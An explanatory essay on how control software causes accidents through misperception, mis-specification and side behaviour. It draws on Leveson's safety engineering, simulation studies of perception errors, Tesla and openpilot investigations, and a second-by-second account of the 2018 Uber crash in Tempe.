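# Why control software fails in safety-critical systems: misperception, wrong specifications and unexpected behaviour

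## What control software does and how it can cause harm

Control software reads sensors and operates parts of a physical system, such as the brakes of a car, the rudder of an aircraft, or the valves and engines of a spacecraft. Engineers were slow to trust it with this job. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recalls in a column for *Communications of the ACM* that until about 1980, computers did calculations for dangerous machines but, with few exceptions, did not control them directly. Software now controls most of these machines, and it has contributed to accidents that killed people and destroyed expensive equipment.

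In many such accidents, every part worked and the software did what its makers had built it to do. In others, something did break, such as when a sensor died or the computer crashed. Explaining how an accident can happen when nothing breaks requires a few ideas from control and safety engineering, beginning with the control loop.

### The control loop

Control software can keep a car a set distance behind the vehicle ahead on a motorway. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver has set a two-second gap, that distance is 60 metres. A radar sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front and how fast that distance is changing. From these readings the software builds a picture of the situation, called the process model. In this example, the model shows one vehicle in the same lane, 50 metres ahead and travelling 3 metres per second slower. A decision rule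 compares the model with the goal and, because the gap is 10 metres too short and shrinking, produces a command to brake. The car slows, the radar measures the new gap, and the software uses this feedback to update the process model. The cycle then repeats.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the same loop for human controllers in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to finding hazards in a design before they cause an accident. Engineers usually call a human controller's process model a mental model. Leveson and Thomas describe a process model as the controller's "beliefs", which for software is shorthand for a set of stored values.

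Process models vary widely in size. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson contrasts a thermostat, which needs only the current and desired temperatures, with air traffic control, which needs a model of a whole airspace. Every process model must contain the relationship that the controller has to maintain (here, a two-second gap), the current values, and the ways the situation can change, such as the car ahead braking or another car cutting in.

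Leveson also names four conditions for control of any kind: a goal, a means of acting on the system, a model of it, and a way to observe it. The car can lose each of these separately. Ice removes the means of acting, because the tyres slide even when the brakes work. Mud on the radar blocks observation. A designer who never thought about motorcycles may have left out a goal. Delay also matters, since sensors take readings at intervals and brakes take a moment to act. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres during a total lag of half a second.

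Control software can cause harm even when only its process model is wrong. Suppose the road bends and the radar beam no longer hits the car ahead. The process model now contains an empty lane, so the decision rule restores the driver's chosen speed, and the car accelerates towards a vehicle that is still there. Every step after the radar reading would have been correct if the lane had been empty. In her column, Leveson calls a wrong model of the controlled process the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control, whether the controller is a person or a computer.

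### Fault, failure, hazard and accident

Everyday speech runs these four words together, and a good deal of confusion about software follows from that.

A fault is a defect in a part, in code or in a specification, such as a corroded radar connector or a wrong number in a data file. It is a fault even if it has had no effect yet. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, which she takes from the requirements that engineers wrote down. A radar that goes dead has failed, but one that meets its specification has not, even if the specification is poor. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance.

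An accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, such as a death or the destruction of a spacecraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles. A car that follows ten metres behind a lorry at motorway speed is in a hazardous state even if the lorry never brakes and nobody is hurt. Distinguishing hazards from accidents helps engineers focus on what they can change, which here is the gap and not the lorry driver's behaviour.

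None of the four guarantees the next. The corroded connector may never interrupt the signal. If it does, the car may detect the dead radar, warn the driver and hand back control without creating a hazard. A car can also follow too closely on a wet road with every part working, because someone chose the gap for dry roads. Leveson (2003) makes the general point in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that failures do not always produce hazards, which can also arise without any failure. An analysis limited to things that might break will miss many possible accidents.

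Reliability and safety differ in the same way. Reliability is the probability that a system meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product year after year while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Her example of an unreliable but safe system is one with a fail-safe design, which leaves it in a harmless state when it breaks down. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is fail-safe because the fault delays trains but does not make them collide.

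Sometimes making a component more reliable makes it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Engineers also cannot tell whether a component is safe by examining it alone. In her column, Leveson imagines someone firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but more dangerous in the mall. Software's safety also depends on its surroundings. Because software releases no energy and cannot burn or explode, whether it is safe depends on the machine it controls and where that machine is.

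Defining safety as the "absence of accidents" is awkward if taken literally, because a dangerous system would count as safe until its first accident. Leveson's practical advice is to eliminate hazards, which avoids this problem because engineers can find hazards before an accident happens.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

Software affects the physical world only by sending or not sending commands. Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe commands and unsafe omissions into four kinds, which they illustrate with an airliner's automatic wheel brakes. The table shows their example alongside the distance-keeping car.

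| Kind of unsafe command | Distance-keeping car | Airliner's automatic brakes |
|---|---|---|
| A needed command is not given | Traffic ahead stops and no brake command follows | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system |
| An unsafe command is given | Hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | Braking during a normal take-off |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts when the gap is already too short | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
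| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the car ahead is still slower | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The same command appears in every row. Braking makes the aircraft safe on landing but endangers it on take-off, so a command is unsafe only in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas remark that engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. The order of commands can also matter. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson describes a chemical reactor that needs cooling water flowing through its condenser before the catalyst goes in. Opening the water valve and opening the catalyst valve are both correct actions, but opening the catalyst valve first creates a hazard.

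Giving an unsafe command includes commanding too much, too little or the wrong direction. For example, an airliner that brakes harder on one side than on the other will turn. Leveson and Thomas state that the four kinds of unsafe command are provably complete, meaning that there is no fifth. An analyst can therefore go through every command in a design and ask the same four questions about each. The analyst still has to think of the contexts that could make a command unsafe, such as a wet road or a lorry behind, and the analysis will leave out any that nobody thinks of.

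These categories describe what went wrong at the output but not why. A missing brake command might come from a failed radar, a process model with no car in it, or a rule that forbids braking in the circumstances. Finding the cause requires understanding how software fails, which is rather different from how hardware fails.

### Why software errors are design errors

Brake pads wear thin and solder joints crack. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate how often failures happen across thousands of parts. They can also fit a spare, on the reasonable assumption that two parts seldom fail at the same moment. Most of traditional reliability engineering relies on such estimates and on this assumption.

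Software does not wear out. Leveson's textbook describes it as "the design of a machine abstracted from its physical realization". Loading the right instructions into a general-purpose computer makes it an autopilot. The computer can break, but the instructions are pure design, so every error in them is a design error, as Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The error is in every copy from the first day, but it has an effect only when particular circumstances trigger it. If a car drives a million kilometres without incident, that is therefore evidence mainly about the situations it met on those kilometres.

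A mechanical controller can only become so complicated before it is too heavy, too slow or impossible to build. Software has no such limit, which makes it attractive, but Leveson calls this freedom the curse of flexibility because it is also quite easy to write a program whose behaviour nobody can work out under all conditions.

In a paper on spacecraft, Leveson examined five losses between 1996 and 1999. In all of them, and in almost all the software-related accidents she knew of, the problem was that the software did something wrong, not that it or the computer running it had stopped working. In most cases the components had operated according to their specifications. This distinction can be unclear. The navigation computers of the Ariane 5 rocket shut themselves down as designed, and Leveson counts that as doing something wrong.

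This is one expert's experience, but a later count is consistent with it. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study by Prokop, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about nine in ten of them in aerospace. In 47 the software produced wrong output, and in eight it stopped producing output. The sample is not random, because the NASA teams included only incidents for which they could find credible documents, and there are probably few of those for a computer that froze and restarted without harm. The sample also includes all five of Leveson's spacecraft, although removing them hardly changes the proportion (42 of 50). The figures still seem sound enough as a rough guide to which kind of failure does the damage.

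If control software stops sending signals, a simple timer can detect the failure because an expected signal doesn't arrive. A wrong command arrives on time and in the proper format, so only a person or device with independent knowledge of the situation can recognize that it is wrong.

Leveson goes further in her column, writing that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from faulty coding of correct, complete and safe requirements. Prokop, however, classes ten of the 55 incidents as ordinary programming errors, including the rounding error that made a Patriot missile battery miss an incoming Scud that killed 28 soldiers in 1991. They disagree partly because Leveson classifies failures by whether the requirements were adequate, while Prokop looks at the kind of mistake in the code. A rounding error that grows with running time could be both a coding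 error and a missing requirement about how long the system must run. Ordinary programming errors are a minority under either approach. Prokop judged that 40 per cent of the incidents came from missing code for a situation nobody had provided for, and remarks that in all 55 the software arguably performed exactly as programmed.

### Misperception, mis-specification and side behaviour

Software that runs as its makers built it can cause harm through three mechanisms, and each has its own place in the control loop.

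Misperception is a wrong or missing entry in the process model. It arises when the software turns raw sensor readings into objects, positions and predicted paths for the model. The car that accelerated in the bend did so because of misperception, not because of a faulty decision rule.

Mis-specification is a mismatch between what the software was told to do and what safety required. The error is in the goal and the decision rule, and the process model may be perfectly accurate. For example, a car may correctly measure and keep a two-second gap but be unable to stop in time because the road is wet. Leveson distinguishes requirements that call for unsafe behaviour from requirements that leave out something safety needs. The wet road could illustrate either, depending on whether anybody considered rain.

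Side behaviour is a harmful action that no one intended, produced by a function built for another purpose or by several functions interacting. It appears at the end of the control loop, where commands affect the rest of the world. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software included a function, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted another missile whenever the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. In their milder example, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars being carried on ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to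 clear the decks.

These categories overlap. Leveson would probably treat many misperceptions as flaws in the requirements, because the requirements should say what the software must do when its readings are poor. That view has some merit, but it can obscure which fix is needed. A better sensor will not correct a wrong decision rule, and rewriting the rule does not help a car whose process model is missing a pedestrian.

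A single accident often involves more than one of these mechanisms. The Mars Polar Lander most likely crashed because its software mistook a false signal from its unfolding legs for a touchdown. The software requirements had not mentioned these signals. The automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept changing its classification of her and also had a built-in delay before braking, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

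## How perception software gets its surroundings wrong

The distance-keeping car in the previous section had one radar and needed to track one vehicle. An automated car in a city needs a process model that includes the position, speed and likely path of dozens of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the software has to update that model roughly ten times a second. Perception software builds the model in steps, each using the output of the one before, so an early error often affects the braking.

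Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps. This makes errors harder to locate, but the kinds of error are the same.

### From sensor readings to a predicted path

Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) along a street where a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. The car will brake in time only if six steps go well enough: raw sensing, detection, classification, fusion, tracking and prediction.

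Raw sensing turns light into camera images, radio echoes into radar returns, and laser reflections into lidar points. (Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses.) A van in front of a pedestrian blocks all three kinds of sensor, which engineers call occlusion, and no later step can recover a pedestrian who left no trace in the readings. Glare and fog degrade the readings less severely. Dirt on a sensor can also add things to the readings that are not there. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an insect that landed on a car's rear camera, after which the software that stitches camera images into a view of the car's surroundings displayed a giant fly. A camera that points one degree to the side misplaces an object 60 metres away by about a metre, which is enough to make a cyclist in the car's lane appear to be outside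 it.

Detection turns the readings into a list of objects, usually as boxes with a position and a size. Each box has a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how closely the readings resemble a kind of object the detector learned from its training data. A missed object is a false negative, and a phantom object is a false positive. When the pedestrian's head first appears above the van's bonnet, the detector may give her a low score because so little of her is visible. Phantoms can come from reflections, a picture of a person on the side of a bus, or a metal bridge that returns a strong radar echo. Because a bridge's echo resembles that of a stopped car, many driver-assistance systems have given little weight to radar echoes from stationary things, which prevents needless braking but makes stopped vehicles easier to miss.

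Classification gives a detected object a label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. A wrong label does less harm than a missed object if the software brakes for anything solid in the vehicle's path. But later steps use the label to predict how the object will move. If the software labels a pedestrian a signpost, it will not predict that she might cross the road. Labels can also change from one moment to the next, as they did before the Tempe collision.

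Fusion combines the objects detected by different sensors into one list. It has to decide, for example, whether a radar echo 40 metres ahead and a box in the camera image belong to the same object. If it treats one object as two, it creates a phantom, and if it merges a pedestrian with the van beside her, she disappears from the list. Fusion also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Requiring two sensors to report an object produces fewer phantoms but more misses than accepting a report from either one.

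Tracking links the objects in successive lists into a tracking history, which it uses to estimate speed and direction. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If her measured position is wrong by the same amount, she may seem to be standing still or walking twice as fast, so the software needs several readings to estimate her speed accurately. It loses the track if she goes undetected for too long or if it links her history to somebody else, as can happen in a crowd. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco lost track of a pedestrian at this step.

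Prediction takes the tracks, the labels and usually a map, and produces one or more likely paths for the next few seconds. A predicted path can be wrong even if all these inputs are correct. A pedestrian who is standing at the kerb and means to wait has the same position and speed as one who is about to step out. The car will travel 45 metres in three seconds, so the software cannot wait to see whether she steps out.

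### The detection threshold

Engineers have to choose the score at which a detection counts as an object. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards a half-hidden pedestrian who scores 0.4. At 0.3, it keeps the pedestrian but also keeps every reflection that scores 0.4. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses but adds false alarms. To reduce both, engineers need a better detector or more evidence, such as data from another sensor or a few more images.

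The trade-off is especially awkward for emergency braking because real emergencies are rare. In this invented example, a fleet of cars drives 10 million kilometres, or 100 million stretches of 100 metres. In 200 of these stretches, something in the road requires an emergency stop. The engineers compare three thresholds.

| Threshold (invented) | Emergencies detected, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
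|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 160 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 190 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 10,000 | 98% |

At the middle threshold, the software detects 95 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on one clear stretch in 100,000. Five out of six alarms are still false, because there are about 500,000 clear stretches for every emergency, enough to produce about five false alarms. For at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the software could raise a false alarm on no more than about two clear stretches in a million.

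Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches eight more emergencies but adds 9,000 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If one needless emergency stop in a thousand leads to a rear-end crash, the lower threshold causes nine crashes to catch eight emergencies. Those crashes may still be milder than the ones it prevents, so engineers cannot choose a threshold just by counting errors.

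### Which errors are dangerous

Standard tests of perception software typically run a detector on thousands of recorded images or lidar scans, compare its output with labels made by people, and report an average. The average does not show whether errors were scattered or came in a row. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 2 per cent of 500 images taken over 50 seconds. If the ten misses are scattered, a tracker can bridge the gaps and the driving may not change at all. If they come in a row, the car ahead is missing from the process model for a full second.

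Position matters as much as timing. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that a standard score penalises the failure to detect a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as the failure to detect a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose measuring an error by the driving effort it would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

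a = Δv² / 2(R − Δv·t)

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance, and t is the delay before the brakes act, which the study sets at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres per second needs to brake at 1.7 metres per second squared if the object is 70 metres away. This is gentle braking. At 20 metres it needs 7.3, which is a full emergency stop.

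For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss, allowing for the object's own acceleration. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking by the time the phantom persists, which gives the speed a car would lose by braking unnecessarily. One phantom in their data never required more than moderate braking, but it lasted 19 seconds, so the speed loss added up to 26 km/h.

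Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three perception systems and two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds they had set for dangerous errors. The measures also changed the ranking of the systems. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (about 40,200 against 36,200), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have slowed the vehicle by half as much again in total. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, produced only about 3,400 phantom cars. It also missed more real cars than either of the others, so part of its advantage may come from the score threshold, which trades phantom cars against missed ones. They used the same threshold for all three systems, although a score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each.

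The share of dangerous errors is probably smaller still. The study counted a collision as possible if the two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, whatever lanes they were in. As a result, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that it scored as critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. The remaining tenth comes to several dozen missed cars for each system. The study did not test how driving software would react to these errors, so it cannot show how many would have ended in a crash.

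Simulations can show this, because the simulated car acts on its faulty process model. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) is about attackers who place objects by the road to confuse lidar. The researchers put the resulting errors directly into the simulated car's list of detected objects instead of simulating the roadside objects, so their findings should also apply to accidental errors. The car had two simple controllers, one for keeping its distance and one for emergency braking when a collision was 1.2 seconds away.

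In runs with normal perception, the car following another vehicle on a motorway never crashed. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the software's list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had usually reappeared before the collision, but the software treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger. This delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres.

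Inserting a phantom object triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs, and nearly three quarters of the phantoms responsible lasted less than 0.3 seconds. None of these runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7 per cent of them the gap in traffic fell below 1.2 seconds just after the braking. False emergency stops fell by 63.7 per cent when an object had to appear in three consecutive readings before the car could make one. This requirement also delays emergency stops for real obstacles, by an amount that depends on the sensor. At ten readings a second, waiting for two more readings takes 0.2 seconds.

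The exact percentages may be unreliable. In the runs with normal perception, the emergency brakes came on 6.1 per cent of the time, even though the shortest recorded time to a collision was 1.6 seconds, well above the 1.2-second trigger. Perhaps the software's estimate differed from the true value, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The mechanism is more convincing than the figures, since any controller that discards an object's history needs time to rebuild it.

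Nascimento and colleagues tested more kinds of error in a different setting, an intersection without traffic lights where the automated car had to cross between five vehicles that had right of way. They ran 18,356 simulations, about half with injected errors. Roughly one in a hundred of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
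|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the field of view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| The process model is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds out of date | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a constant proportion | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Phantoms raised the odds of a collision here, unlike on the simulated motorway. This makes sense because the car had to choose a gap in the traffic, and a phantom could make it choose a worse one. The figures probably understate how dangerous each error is once it happens, because many runs must have had no injected error. Nascimento and colleagues gave each error a 1 to 50 per cent chance of occurring, either once per run or at every cycle of the software, and the error-free runs would have been common in the once-per-run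 group.

In both simulations, missing a real vehicle is worse than seeing an imaginary one, but each covers only a few traffic situations. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) studied where on the road a miss would do the most harm. Their model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states. They then set the perception software to miss one hazard in 1,000, first in all the hazardous states and then in only one at a time.

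Hazards that the software missed during fast driving between intersections added most to the probability of a serious accident, followed by those it missed during fast driving at intersections. If misses could happen anywhere, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was about one in 1,000, and it fell tenfold when the software missed only one hazard in 10,000. The ranking depends heavily on how often each situation occurs. In the recordings, drivers went from steady fast driving to hard braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice within them. The model covers only collisions between cars, so a developer worried about pedestrians could not use it to justify neglecting slow city streets. Because its probabilities rest partly on assumed values, they are best used for comparison.

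### Tesla's crashes and the US investigations

Two fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, are examples of such misses on real roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both.

In May 2016, a lorry near Williston, Florida, turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 119 km/h. The car drove under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. The forward collision warning and the automatic emergency brakes did not respond either. Nothing in the car had broken, but these functions were built mainly to respond to the rear ends of vehicles travelling in the same direction and could not recognise the side of a trailer. The NTSB also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver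 for relying too much on the automation.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot on a motorway in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the triangular area between the main road and a left-hand exit. The NTSB attributed this to the vision software's limited ability to keep the car in the correct lane. Autopilot had been following another vehicle at about 100 km/h. Once that vehicle was no longer ahead, the car sped up towards the driver's chosen speed and hit a crash cushion at 114 km/h, killing the driver. The process model was right that there was no vehicle ahead, but it did not include the cushion. According to the NTSB, the collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect it.

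The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator responsible for vehicle defects and recalls, has since investigated both misses and false alarms in newer Teslas. It opened a phantom-braking investigation in 2022 after drivers of Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of sudden braking for no reason, and closed it on 2 July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA had 300 reports when it began but received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA also concluded that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for a following vehicle to hit them. Complaint counts are a rough measure, since drivers may get used to a fault and stop reporting it, but that alone is unlikely to explain such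 a large fall.

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) over missed vehicles in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when glare, fog or dust was degrading the images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detection software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

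In such a crash, the perception software fails to detect a vehicle, and a second program fails to detect that the first can no longer perceive its surroundings reliably. The second program has its own threshold for issuing a warning, because a driver who is warned about every patch of low sun will soon ignore the warnings. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

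In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The case was still open in early December 2026. Nine crashes in such a large fleet do not establish a crash rate, especially as gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has not yet established whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

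Stopped vehicles remain a problem for other makers' software too. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, a driver-assistance program from comma.ai that owners can add to many existing cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the cars had run into stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11 others.

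## The 2018 Tempe collision, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), the sensors and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Uber was still developing the system, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if it went wrong.

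The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the crash, including a timeline that investigators drew up from the car's data. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at close to the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). It carried a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its automated driving system (ADS) reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

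### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 107 metres ahead and had walked three metres into the road from the median on the car's left. The ADS tracked her until the crash but kept changing its label for her and its prediction of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, out of the car's way |
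| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

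Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but each time the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the road alongside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the side she was walking towards.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked and the ADS detected an emergency. It then held back braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, with the car less than four metres from Herzberg, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

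The car had been travelling at 44.6 mph two and a half seconds earlier, and it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg. The ADS had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that a communication delay makes it unclear whether the emergency slowdown began at all before the operator took over.

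### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

The ADS predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which gave its speed and direction. The software assigned the goal based on the object's label and location. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had been tracking Herzberg by lidar for a second, but when it changed her label from "other" to "vehicle", it treated her as a new object with no past and no measurable speed. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path. Herzberg's label kept switching between "vehicle" and "other", so the software repeatedly discarded the evidence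 that she was moving.

The lost history may not fully explain the wrong prediction. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for a person walking at normal speed to move about a metre and a half towards the car's lane. Yet from 2.5 seconds on, the ADS kept predicting that the supposed cyclist would ride along the lane to the left. The NTSB warns that its timeline omits many of the factors the ADS used, but the system seems to have given more weight to the cyclist's assumed goal than to the measured movement.

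A steady and correct label might have helped, although the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use such a pedestrian's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Both NTSB documents attribute this to the lack of a crosswalk, which is puzzling because their descriptions of the design mention crosswalks only in connection with goals. The bicycle at her side may have made her harder to classify, but the investigation did not establish that.

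### When braking had to begin

The ADS could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, could not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. Tempe police found that the car could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that stretch of road.

The NTSB did not publish a stopping distance for these limits, so the following is a rough estimate from its figures. At 44.6 mph, the car was moving at 19.9 metres per second. Building up to full braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, during which the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second and travels

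19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 26 metres

It then has 15 metres per second left to lose at the full 7 metres per second squared, which takes another

15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The total is about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The ADS therefore had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time within its own limits. At that moment it had classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

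The estimate leaves out the slope of the road, any delay before the brakes respond, and the slight slowing for the turn. It also assumes that the car had to stop completely. Herzberg was walking out of the car's path, so gentler or later braking might have given her time to get clear.

### An emergency defined by the braking limits

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared or jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. The ADS was not allowed to exceed either limit, so by the time it detected an emergency, it could no longer prevent the collision by braking.

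The ADS then began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this step because false alarms could otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Any detection threshold involves a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. The ADS did not alert the operator when the second began.

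When the one-second delay ended, the ADS was supposed to brake up to its limits if that would avoid the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. A collision that was unavoidable within those limits at the start of the delay would still be unavoidable at the end, with the car some 20 metres closer, unless the danger had eased, for example because the alarm was false or the pedestrian had stepped back. If a real obstacle stayed in the way, the car would not brake hard at all.

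Removing the one-second wait alone would have made little difference, though it is probably the most striking of Uber's design rules. When the ADS recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table gives estimates of what would have happened if the car had begun to brake then.

| Braking that begins 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching Herzberg's position |
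|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits (7 m/s², jerk of 5 m/s³) | 40 metres | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Same deceleration, jerk of 20 m/s³ | 30 metres | 24 mph (38 km/h) |
| All the braking the road allowed (0.92 g), after a 0.2-second delay | 25 metres | 15 mph (24 km/h) |

These figures are also rough, because they leave out the slowing already under way and an error of one metre in the distance would change the last speed by about 3 mph. But they suggest that the jerk limit mattered more than the suppression. Under Uber's limits, the car would have reached Herzberg before the brakes built up to full force, so immediate braking would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph.

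The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development and prone to false alarms. It objected to combining this with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and found that not braking in such cases had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever the ADS took over. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

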